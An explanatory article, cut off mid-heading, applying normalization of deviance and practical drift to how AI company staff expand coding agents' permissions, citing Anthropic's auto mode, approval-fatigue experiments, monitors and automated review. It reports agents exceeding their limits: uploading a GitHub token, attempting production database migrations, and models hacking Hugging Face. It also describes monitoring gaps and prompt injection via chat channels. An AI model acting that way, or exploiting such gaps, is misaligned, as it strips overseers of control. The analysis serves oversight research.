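# Normalization of expanding agent autonomy among AI company staff

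## What are normalization of deviance and practical drift?

Normalization of deviance and practical drift are terms from organizational safety research, which studies how accidents happen in places such as space agencies, airlines and armed forces. Both describe a slow process in which a group comes to accept a risk it would once have refused. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the first term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), and Scott Snook, a career military officer, introduced the second in *Friendly Fire* (2000). Both ideas apply to AI companies because staff there now delegate work to AI systems that act on their own, and the same staff decide day to day how closely to monitor those systems.

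Suppose an engineer at such a company starts using a coding agent, an AI model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as running code, changing files and reading the results. In the first week, the agent shows her a permission prompt before each action, asking her to approve it. She reads every prompt and refuses a few, including one for a command that would have deleted a folder she needed. A few weeks later she approves most of them at a glance, since nearly all are harmless and reading them takes longer than the work. Then she tells the agent to stop asking about tests, then about edits, then about network access. By the third month the agent runs without asking for approval, and she starts it in the evening and looks at the result in the morning.

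Over those months she has widened both the agent's authority (what it may do and reach) and its autonomy (how long and how far it acts without a person approving or checking its steps). Either can change without the other. An agent may run all night in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what it can reach, with a good deal of autonomy but little authority. There are also settings between approving every step and approving none. In the auto mode of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, a classifier decides on most permission requests in the user's place.

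A safety researcher who knew nothing about software would recognize the pattern in the engineer's three months. She came to treat unread commands as safe without ever deliberately deciding that they were. Nobody had noticed a harmful action, though one may have occurred. Each week she compared her habits with those of the week before, so the change always looked small. Colleagues who rely on her code may still assume that somebody reads the commands. She may be right that they are safe, since watching an agent for three months can teach a person something true about it. But a sound lesson and a mistaken one would feel much the same to her.

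### The Challenger launch

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven crew members died. Rubber seals called O-rings, which kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the booster rockets, had failed in the cold. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, that its managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and that the temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

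Vaughan took up the case because she wanted to study an organization that had broken its own rules, and the presidential commission's report on the accident seemed to describe one. She went to the National Archives, read the documents behind the report, and concluded that the commission had misunderstood the language NASA's managers used to talk about risk. The managers had a clear procedure for making decisions and had followed it consistently.

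In her account, the history of the joint repeats the same five steps. Engineers find a sign of danger after a flight, such as an O-ring eroded by hot gas. NASA officially acknowledges the possible hazard. Engineers review the evidence. Managers formally accept the risk. The shuttle flies, and when it returns with new damage the cycle starts over. None of these steps is sinister, and most are what you would want a careful agency to do. The problem was that engineers compared the new damage each time with the damage accepted in the previous round, although the original design had allowed for none. The limit on acceptable damage therefore rose, but NASA did not notice because no single decision raised it much.

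The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, reviewed this history and treated the first acceptance of erosion as the turning point. Once engineers had concluded that the joint could tolerate some erosion, they took later erosion as proof that it was behaving as predicted. The Board compared NASA's "experience base", the damage engineers had already seen the shuttle survive, to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold larger and larger deviations. Engineers treated this damage as evidence of a safety margin that justified the next flight. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a teaching text, counts O-ring damage on 14 of the 24 flights before the Challenger accident.

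In January 1985, a year before the Challenger accident, a shuttle launched after standing on the pad through three nights of unprecedented cold. Engineers later found that gas had eroded the first O-ring in a joint, reached the second, and blackened the putty between them. The joint had nearly failed. Safety researchers call this a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The engineers took it seriously at first, but then concluded that it mattered less because the erosion of the first ring was within the range of past experience, the second ring was undamaged, and such cold was unlikely to return to Florida. They recognized that they needed data on how temperature affected erosion, but gave the work low priority because they no longer considered the problem urgent. On the eve of the Challenger launch, they were worried about the cold but had no test results to support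 their concern. According to the Board, program managers had also demoted the joint from Criticality 1 on NASA's list of critical parts to 1-R, where the R stands for redundant, and had closed it out of the problem-reporting system in the month before the launch.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why people so close to the hardware missed the trend by looking at the warnings in the order the engineers received them. Some warnings were mixed. A flight with damage would be followed by a flight or two with little or none, which convinced the engineers that their latest fix had worked. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too odd to recur. After enough flights, erosion had become routine, so the engineers took its return as a sign that the machine was working as expected. The shuttle was also an experimental vehicle on which many parts had problems on every mission, so one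 more anomaly did not stand out.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette. The Columbia board rejected the comparison as hindsight, because a person who plays Russian roulette knows that the next shot may kill. NASA stopped flying, sometimes for months, when it found a fault that could obviously lead to disaster, such as a cracked fuel duct. That seems to be the best evidence for Vaughan's reading, because managers who were knowingly gambling with the crew to protect the schedule would have had as much reason to fly with a cracked duct as with a worn seal.

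The word "deviance" can mislead. After the accident, outsiders saw flying with eroded seals as deviant, but inside NASA it had conformed to accepted practice. Even exceptions had a procedure. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* recounts that NASA waived its requirements for the O-rings, which made it acceptable to fly with minimal erosion. Vaughan found that staff believed they had done everything possible for safety by following all the rules. This diligence was part of the problem, because it made them confident in conclusions that following the rules had never really tested. The presidential commission had put more weight on individual managers, who in its view kept problems to themselves and took growing risks because they had got away with the last one. Vaughan and the commission agree that the risks escalated but differ on how much the managers understood. The Columbia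 board relied heavily on Vaughan's sociological account but added that individuals must always answer for their actions.

Vaughan adds two conditions to the repeated cycle. One is production pressure, the pull of schedules, competition and output against caution. She describes a "culture of production" at NASA that grew out of decisions made in Washington. The agency had to meet its schedule to keep its annual funding from Congress, so cost and deadlines came to matter as much as engineering in daily work. The pressure affected how time was allocated, and seldom came as an order to ignore a danger. NASA could delay a launch for a fault that clearly threatened a flight, but not for a thorough analysis of an ambiguous fault that the vehicle seemed to be tolerating. O-ring erosion was ambiguous, and launches continued while engineers worked on a permanent fix.

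The other condition is structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for the way division of labor keeps safety information from those who need it, even when no one is hiding it. The O-ring problem was widely known at NASA, but its seriousness was not. Before each launch NASA held a Flight Readiness Review, a four-level process that was formal, open and deliberately adversarial, but its senior members depended on the project groups for engineering analysis. When a project group judged the erosion acceptable, each higher level built on that conclusion, and the review ended up approving the pattern it was meant to catch. NASA's internal safety office got its budget and authority from the organization it was checking and could not run its own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected only occasionally. This complicates the popular lesson that people should speak up, because the Thiokol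 engineers did speak up, but to people who had learned over several years to regard the problem as familiar.

### The 1994 shootdown over Iraq

The accident Snook studied involved less paperwork and more distance between people. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. A coalition was protecting Kurdish refugees there and patrolling a no-fly zone above them. The weather was clear and the crews were experienced. An AWACS, a radar aircraft whose officers track and direct other planes, was controlling both flights. Leveson, Allen and Storey note in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that investigators counted over 130 mistakes and could not trace the accident to a single cause.

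Snook's explanation was practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure", as his publisher, Princeton University Press, quotes him. He laid the process out as a matrix. One axis is how tightly units depend on each other at a given moment, and the other is whether people act by the rules or by the needs of the task. An organization moves through the four quadrants in turn. *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) describes the stages, which can be compared with the events over Iraq.

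In the first stage, planners write the procedure for the worst case, with many safeguards that assume close coordination. For the no-fly zone, the written order required fighters to sweep the area before any other allied aircraft entered. Aircraft inside the zone were to use a particular radio frequency and transmit a particular identification code.

In the second stage, people follow the procedure and find that it fits badly. The emergency it was written for does not come, so the extra steps look wasteful. This pushes them into the third stage, in which each unit adapts the rules to its own work. Black Hawk crews flew so often to a town just inside the zone that they obtained an official exception to the rule about the fighter sweep. Inside the zone, they also kept the radio frequency and identification code they used outside it. Air Force briefings simplified the rules for engaging an unknown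 aircraft, and some pilots lost track of the details. The third stage is stable and can last for years. The units seldom need each other, so their separate adaptations do no harm, and with each quiet day the adapted practice becomes more of a habit, "legitimized through unremarkable repetition" in Snook's phrase.

The fourth stage is failure. An event requires the close coordination of the original plan, and each unit acts as if the others still follow the written rules, although it no longer does so itself. That morning the helicopters had entered the zone about an hour before the fighters. Nobody had told the fighter pilots about the exception, and almost everyone involved had told them that there would be no friendly helicopters in the area. Their instruments picked up a slow, low aircraft that did not answer with the expected code. The AWACS controllers, who had tracked the Black Hawks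 earlier, did not suggest that it might be friendly. The lead pilot made one visual pass, mistook the helicopters for Russian-built Hinds, which Iraq flew, and fired without waiting for the approval that the rules required.

Leveson and colleagues add details that count against blaming the accident on careless crews. The helicopters' use of the other frequency had been presented to the operation's commander as a safety measure, because they lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. Helicopter pilots also testified that they had complained in October 1993 that fighters were locking their radar onto the Black Hawks too often, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters. They got new radios after the accident.

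### Migration and drift into failure

Jens Rasmussen, who worked on industrial risk at the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, described a more general mechanism. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes work as moving within three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of safe performance. Rules never fix every detail of a job (he notes that civil servants go on strike by working according to the rules), so people try small variations. Workers look for ways to spend less effort and managers push for lower costs, and both pressures move work away from the first two boundaries and toward the third. Safety campaigns counter this movement only while they continue. Rasmussen also explained how extra layers of protection can erode unnoticed. When a system has several independent defenses, breaching one has no visible effect, so the person who breaches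 it gets no warning. Whether the breach is dangerous depends on what people in other departments have done to their own defenses. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a later simulation that reproduces the movement toward the safety limit, but because the simulation is built from Rasmussen's assumptions, it can show only that they are consistent with each other.

Sidney Dekker, an aviation safety researcher, called the process drift into failure. His paper *Why we need new accident models* examines the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 in 2000, in which a screw mechanism that moved the tailplane wore out and broke. In the mid-1960s the manufacturer had recommended greasing it every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval grew to 700 hours by 1985, 1,000 by 1987, 1,200 by 1991 and 1,600 by 1994. In 1996 the task moved to a schedule of every eight months, which for this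 airline meant about 2,550 hours. The interval between checks for wear grew from 2,500 hours to about 9,550 over a similar period. Committees of manufacturers, operators and regulators supported the maintenance changes, and by Dekker's account nobody broke a rule. He points out that an airline can immediately measure what it saves by servicing an aircraft less often but cannot measure the safety it gives up, and a safe landing seems to confirm that the change was safe.

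All four theories share a weakness, which is that they were developed by working backward from disasters. Bisbey observes that direct empirical research on practical drift is lacking and that knowledge of it comes from studying accidents after the fact. Nobody has counted the organizations that adapted their rules for decades and came to no harm. Dekker himself has written that departures from procedure may be as common before safe outcomes as before accidents. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel goes further, arguing that variation in how people work usually leads to success because they learn to handle conditions the rules did not foresee. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, which quotes both men, replies that departures from procedure are only one part of drift, since people's perception of risk changes as well. That seems right, but how often drift ends without harm is still unknown. A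 departure from the rules is therefore not evidence of danger until one knows what kind of change it was.

### Changed standard, broken rule, open decision

A standard is the rule or accepted limit that a practice can deviate from. In normalization of deviance, the standard itself changes. The group reinterprets warning signs as acceptable until it no longer considers the behavior a fault. The engineer's team would be normalizing deviance if it used to stop work whenever an agent touched files outside its project, saw this happen ten times without damage, and now considers it normal agent behavior.

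In practical drift, the written standard stays the same while people's conduct moves away from it. The engineer would be drifting if her company still required her to review each command but she had stopped reading them. If someone showed her the rule, she would probably agree that she was breaking it, whereas her team in the first example would not think it was doing anything wrong.

A third possibility, innocent in principle, is authorized expansion, in which the people entitled to widen an agent's authority do so openly and on stated evidence. For example, the company might let agents run tests in a sandbox without approval prompts because its security staff had attacked the sandbox and recorded what escaped. The engineer's third month could look exactly the same to her in this case.

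Official approval doesn't show which of these has taken place. NASA's managers formally accepted the O-ring risk before each launch, and regulators agreed to longer intervals between Alaska Airlines' wear checks. Those decisions looked like authorized expansion, but much of the evidence for them was that nothing had gone wrong yet, and each was judged against the last exception. For a decision to count as authorized expansion, the people making it have to compare the new limit with the original one, be able to explain why the reason for the original no longer holds, and tell the people who depend on the old rule. The Black Hawks had an official exception to the fighter sweep, but the pilots who shot them down didn't know about it.

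The processes can also add to each other. After the crash of Flight 261, investigators found no sign that the mechanism had been adequately greased at its last scheduled service, and it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without any grease. The approved interval between greasings had already grown to about eight times the original, and maintenance then failed to meet even that looser standard. In the same way, a company could openly allow its agents to run tests unprompted, on good evidence, and an engineer could take that as permission to stop checking what the agents send over the network.

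## How much authority have AI company staff given their agents?

The engineer in these examples is fictional, but people who build coding agents tell similar stories. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Simon Willison (2026) interviewed two of them. Cat Wu, who works on product management for Claude Code, recalled that when it came out in February 2025 she read every permission prompt "extremely carefully" and often refused. By July 2026, she said, almost everyone at Anthropic used auto mode. Her colleague Thariq Shihipar no longer remembered pressing the button to allow an action.

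Recollections like these make up much of the public evidence on what staff permit. AI companies publish figures on how much of the finished work an agent produced and how long it worked unattended, which is a measure of autonomy. Few of their figures describe the agent's authority, meaning the scope of its permissions.

The amount of code an agent writes is a poor measure of its authority. An agent could write all of a company's code and have almost no authority if a person read each line before merging it (adding it to the shared code), while an agent that wrote very little would have a good deal if it could put its code into the product unread. The length of time an agent works unattended is a better clue, since an agent that has to ask before each action cannot work all night. A long run therefore implies that somebody allowed some actions in advance, but it doesn't show which ones, because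 an agent could spend six hours either reading files or deleting them.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

The most detailed evidence from 2025 is about Anthropic's employees. In August, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analyzed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August. It published the results in December as *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025).

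Staff reported using Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier by their own recollection. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to it. Some may have taken the phrase to mean work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only light oversight. In interviews, they described handing over tasks that were easy to check, self-contained, boring, or harmless if wrong, such as throwaway research code. They kept high-level design for themselves, though many said that boundary was shifting.

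Anthropic counted the longest chain of tool calls (single actions, such as editing a file or running a command) that Claude made in each transcript without a person stepping in. The average rose from 9.8 in February to 21.2 in August, while the average number of human turns in a transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Staff stepped in less often even though the tasks were getting harder, which might have been expected to make them step in more. Average task complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the share of transcripts in which staff used Claude to build new features rose from 14% to 37%.

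The survey and the transcripts are consistent if people had moved from checking each step to checking the result. An engineer who lets Claude make twenty edits and then carefully reviews the result has not fully delegated the task, but she no longer has a say in how Claude does it. That matters little for a bug fix, which she can test, but more when a step can do harm that the result doesn't show, such as sending a private file over the network.

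Many of those interviewed said their trust grew with use. One had started with basic questions about the programming language Rust and now used Claude Code for all coding. Another engineer compared this to adopting Google Maps, at first only for unknown routes, then for routes that were familiar except for the last mile, and finally for the daily commute, trusting that the app had "considered all options". The comparison also illustrates a problem, because a driver who always follows the app can tell from arriving on time that the route was good enough, but no longer finds out whether another road was better.

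Anthropic lists several reasons for caution, including that the survey was not anonymous and that every respondent worked for the company whose product they were assessing. Sixty-eight people answered an open call on internal channels, and 64 more came from 207 whom the researchers contacted directly. The interviewees were the first 53 to respond. Enthusiasts are probably overrepresented, in which case the typical employee delegated even less than the survey suggests. The transcript figures are the most reliable in the study because they do not depend on who volunteered, but they show changes in the mix of work, not in its total amount.

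### Code that Claude writes, and code that nobody else reads

The figures from 2026 are much larger. ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself* reports that Krieger estimated at a conference on February 3 that Claude wrote "effectively 100%" of the code for most Anthropic products. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, gives a measured figure of more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This figure credits Claude only with lines merged to production that Anthropic's tracking can attribute to it. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code, and the tracking misses some of the lines Claude wrote.

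The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a crude measure of work, and the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August risk report described internal research as significantly faster with AI help, but not yet twice as fast.

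The volume of code still matters for authority, because somebody has to decide what goes into the product. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. A company in that position can merge less code, review it less carefully, or automate the review. Anthropic has automated review for part of its code.

Wu told Willison that the Claude Code team began with human review of every change. It then looked for groups of files in which Claude's automated reviewer was "catching 100% of the issues", and stopped requiring a human reviewer for those. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to a set of tests for later versions of the reviewer. The team took more than six months to reach the present arrangement. Designated owners still read and approve every change to the core of the product, and an owner must also approve changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions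 that the model receives). Wu said the general aim was a world "where humans don't need to be in the loop".

Of the changes Anthropic's staff have described, this one comes closest to authorized expansion. The team widened the limit in steps, based on evidence it could name, and kept the old rule where a mistake would do the most harm. The weak point is the "100%", which can only mean all the issues that somebody eventually found. From a test on past failures, Anthropic estimates that the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, if it had read every change to the company's codebase. The two numbers need not conflict, since Wu was talking about selected files and the test covered only bugs that the engineers had missed. But a third is far too low to justify removing human reviewers everywhere.

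### Agents in the chat channels

Claude Tag is an agent that works in a team's channels on Slack, a workplace chat service. Wu also said that an internal version lands 65% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) of Anthropic's product engineering team. Staff can tell it to watch a channel for bug reports, write a fix for each one and notify the engineer who last worked on that part of the code. It keeps doing this for as long as the channel exists.

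This changes agents' authority as well as their output. Previously, an agent acted when a person gave it a task, and that person knew what the task was. An agent watching a channel starts tasks nobody assigned. It can also take instructions from anyone in the channel, search all of the company's public channels for context, and use its own credentials instead of an employee's. Shihipar warned that if customers can post in a feedback channel, the agent reads whatever they write, including text designed to mislead it. He said auto mode is the safeguard that makes the product workable.

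Wu did not say how many of those pull requests a person read before they were merged. Only the automated reviewer checks some of the outer parts of Claude Code, so a few changes may now go from a bug report to the product without anyone reading the code.

### Work that Claude leads

Agents have also been working unattended for longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that in the longest Claude Code sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The rise was smooth across model releases. Better models alone would be expected to cause a jump with each release, so some of the rise probably came from people giving the same model more autonomy. The data cover users in general, so they do not show how long Anthropic's staff let the agent run.

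Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year, and treats this as a sign that the code works. Staff may also be watching less closely. Anthropic has a Claude model judge whether each session succeeded, and a session passes if the agent clearly completed the task without requiring corrections. People who check less also make fewer corrections, which could raise the success rate. On the most open-ended tasks, that rate reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months before. Inattention is unlikely to explain all of a rise that large, but it could explain part of it, and the measure doesn't distinguish better work from less checking.

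In September the company tried to rate its research as a whole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first measure uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, at AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

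Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or higher, and none was rated AL5. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting figure as 1% in March. Anthropic produced the ratings itself from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI's work carries risk.

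This 26% measures something different from the "fully delegate" answers of a year earlier. In the survey, individuals said what they could hand over, in some cases with no checking. The index rates the company's work and assumes a supervisor throughout. That supervisor could read each change as it comes or look at the result the next morning, and the engineer in the opening example did both, three months apart.

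Mint also reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. A monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 over the month. A second system went through the transcripts afterwards, flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and passed about 50 a week to people.

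Business Today reports that one or two in every thousand transcripts were flagged. If both figures describe the same set, the agents produced between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, and this process sent one in every one to two million to a person. Engineers also see what their own agents do, so people see some of the rest. But nobody can approve a billion decisions one at a time, so staff have to set permissions in advance, as rules that software applies. The number of blocked actions shows how often the monitor steps in, but not what the rules allow.

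### Outside checks, OpenAI and Google

Nearly all of these figures come from the company they describe. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has examined some of the evidence. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about a risk report Anthropic issued in February 2026, recommended that Anthropic's surveys of internal model use have larger samples, different framing and finer answer options.

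METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in November, after Anthropic had given the evaluators a high degree of access. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. Because Anthropic chose what to withhold, this is ordinary confidentiality rather than the structural secrecy that Vaughan described, though it leaves outsiders in much the same position. The assessment also concerned how much AI speeds up research, not what the agents are allowed to do.

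News coverage of Anthropic's September figures also mentions OpenAI but gives no comparable percentages for it. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* mentions an early September post on automating research, in which OpenAI also acknowledged pausing some training after its models had hacked the startup Hugging Face. Soni reports that on September 16 the company said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorized behavior by its models, and it disclosed six. Such reports can show where an agent went beyond its authority, but not how much authority staff had granted.

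ITPro reports only that Google has increased its volume of AI-written code, without giving a number. An increase in output doesn't show what Google's staff permit their agents to do.

### What the figures reveal about permission

The table lists the main figures by date, with the people or company behind each.

| Date | Company | Measure | Value | Who measured it | Bearing on authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
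| Feb to Aug 2025 | Anthropic | Longest chain of tool calls per transcript | 9.8, rising to 21.2 | Anthropic, from 200,000 transcripts | Indirect: unattended length |
| Aug 2025 | Anthropic | Staff able to "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work | More than half | Anthropic, from 132 self-reports | Indirect: trust in results |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Code written by Claude, most products | "Effectively 100%" | Krieger's estimate, in ITPro | None: output |
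| May 2026 | Anthropic | Merged code written by Claude | Over 80% | Anthropic, from its own tracking | None alone: depends on who reviews |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Product pull requests landed by Claude Tag | 65% | Wu's statement to Willison | Partial: agent starts tasks itself |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Staff using auto mode | "Almost every single person" | Wu's statement to Willison | Direct: a classifier approves most actions |
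| Aug 2026 | Anthropic | AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% | Anthropic's own ratings, in Mint | Indirect: how closely people direct |
| Aug 2026 | Anthropic | Agents at work at one time | About 30,000 | Anthropic's records, in Mint | None: scale |
| Aug 2026 | Anthropic | Agent decisions blocked | 1 in 47,000 | Anthropic's monitor, in Mint | Partial: how often limits apply |

Only one row deals directly with permission, and it rests on a manager's remark in an interview. Most details about what agents can access come from anecdotes. In one from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, changing one setting at a time, and found the cause in about two hours. Anthropic tells the story to illustrate Claude's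 skill, but it also shows an engineer giving an agent access to live training systems during an emergency. It is unclear from the account whether such access was already routine or became so afterwards.

None of these reports and interviews contains a dated record of which actions staff's agents could take without asking, who changed the rules, and why. The closest is Wu's recollection of careful reading of every prompt in February 2025, the first internal use of auto mode in January 2026, and near-universal use by July. Vaughan could trace how much O-ring damage NASA accepted from flight to flight because NASA had written down each decision. AI companies presumably have similar records, since software has to store a permission to apply it.

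## How does a run without incident lead staff to grant more?

Anthropic has documented auto mode more fully than any other expansion of agents' authority. Its history shows how a run without incident, meaning a period in which nobody noticed a harmful agent action, can lead to broader permissions. Most of the figures describe Claude Code's users in general, of whom Anthropic's staff are a small part, and they come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

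### What harmless approvals teach

Claude Code at first asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). Anthropic's March 2026 announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, called this default "purposefully conservative". An engineer who approves a command sees it finish and her work move forward, but she doesn't see harm that occurs elsewhere. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of agent misbehavior, including a case in which an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token, which works like a password to a code-hosting service, to an internal computing cluster. The engineer's task could still have succeeded.

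People tend to underrate rare outcomes even when they see every outcome, as Hertwig, Barron and colleagues found in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). In the study, 100 students at the Technion in Israel chose between pairs of options with small real payoffs. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their odds. The other half could click two buttons as often as they liked, with each click drawing one outcome, before making a single choice that counted.

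In one of the six problems, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average. Of the students who had read the odds, 36% gambled, while 72% of the 25 who had learned by clicking did. Twelve of those 25 had seen the big loss less than 10% of the time, and all twelve gambled, compared with six of the other thirteen. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average.

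Small samples explain much of the gap. The median student clicked only 15 times before choosing, and in so few clicks a rare outcome usually appears less often than its odds suggest, or not at all. Students also gave more weight to recent clicks. The second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. By the same logic, an engineer would give little weight in autumn to a bad command she refused in spring.

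In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) argue that people underweight rare events beyond what sampling error explains, whereas Fox and Hadar attributed the effect to sampling error alone. If staff underweight incidents only because each person sees too few cases, a shared incident log would largely fix the problem. A log would help less if staff also discount rare events they already know about.

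The students saw what they had drawn after every click, whereas engineers learn only of harm that someone notices. But an engineer who could lose a production database has more reason to be careful than a student who risked a few cents.

A near miss can strengthen an engineer's impression that an agent is safe, when it ought to correct it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, to failure, or to a near miss in which chance had helped avert failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and significantly differently after a failure. In further studies, people who knew of a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their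 estimate of the odds of failure. An engineer could therefore estimate an agent's risk correctly and still act as if the risk had fallen.

In a later paper, excerpted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), the same two researchers and Matthew Cronin report that the effect depends on how people interpret a near miss. People take more risk when they see it as a disaster that did not occur. Anthropic's log also records an agent's attempt to run migrations (changes to the structure of stored data) on a production database. Someone who hears of such an attempt could conclude either that nothing broke or that agents will try this. Anthropic drew the second conclusion and used the log in designing auto mode.

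### When approval becomes a reflex

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people see a familiar permission prompt and stop paying attention to the command in it. When the company introduced auto mode, it reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove inattention, since a careful reader would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do push back on larger questions. But a person may reject a plan because she prefers another design, which doesn't show that she would notice a dangerous command.

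The company got better evidence from an experiment it ran through a research vendor. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

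Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. One would expect this decline if approving harmless commands wears down attention. But most testers approved the dangerous command even early on, before they could have formed much of a habit in the session, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. Some of the rest may be because the testers were working in unfamiliar code and had no project of their own at stake. The experiment didn't include engineers working on their own systems, who might do much better.

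Research on older kinds of automation found a similar weakness. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this. For an engineer who answers dozens of prompts in the middle of a project, the project is the competing task.

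### Standing exceptions and switched-off prompts

Once an engineer approves commands by reflex, the prompts only delay her, and she can remove them for one kind of command at a time. She clicks "don't ask again" or writes an allow-rule, a line in her settings that lets certain commands run without approval. She sees a repetitive prompt disappear, but not the later commands that the rule will also allow.

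By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule of this kind for shell commands, and the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% whose rules covered an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives. It considers the two essentially equivalent in practice. A rule for Python names only one program, so the person who writes it may think she has made a small exception.

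Some people then switch the permission prompts off entirely. Claude Code has a bypass setting, which users can turn on with an option that contains the word "dangerously", and Anthropic advises against using it outside isolated environments. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had either used the bypass or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the bypass on. Some of those sessions probably ran in a sandbox, where this can be a sensible choice. In the others, any action the engineer would have refused had already happened by the time she saw the finished work.

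Her colleagues see even less, since these settings are usually personal. Allspaw (2026), in *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, written for the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs, explains this kind of concealment with a pattern that David Woods and Sidney Dekker described for new technology in complex work. The technology raises expectations and brings complications that nobody planned for. People invent workarounds to meet the expectations anyway. The workarounds hide the complications from everyone else, so from a distance the system seems to run smoothly. When something goes wrong that the workarounds cannot handle, outsiders blame human error.

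In one of Allspaw's cases, developers keep private rules, such as never letting an agent change the login code, and these rules may be the only thing keeping the system working. In another, staff edit customer messages drafted by an AI model. After a run of messages without major trouble, they edit more lightly and their checklists get shorter, until the task looks like a "solved problem". Allspaw says he constructed these cases to see whether the pattern plausibly fits, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

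Most of the private rules he describes add caution, but an allow-rule removes it. A manager cannot tell the two apart from the output, because she sees quick work and no incidents whether her engineers have developed good habits of suspicion or have stopped checking.

### The workaround becomes a feature

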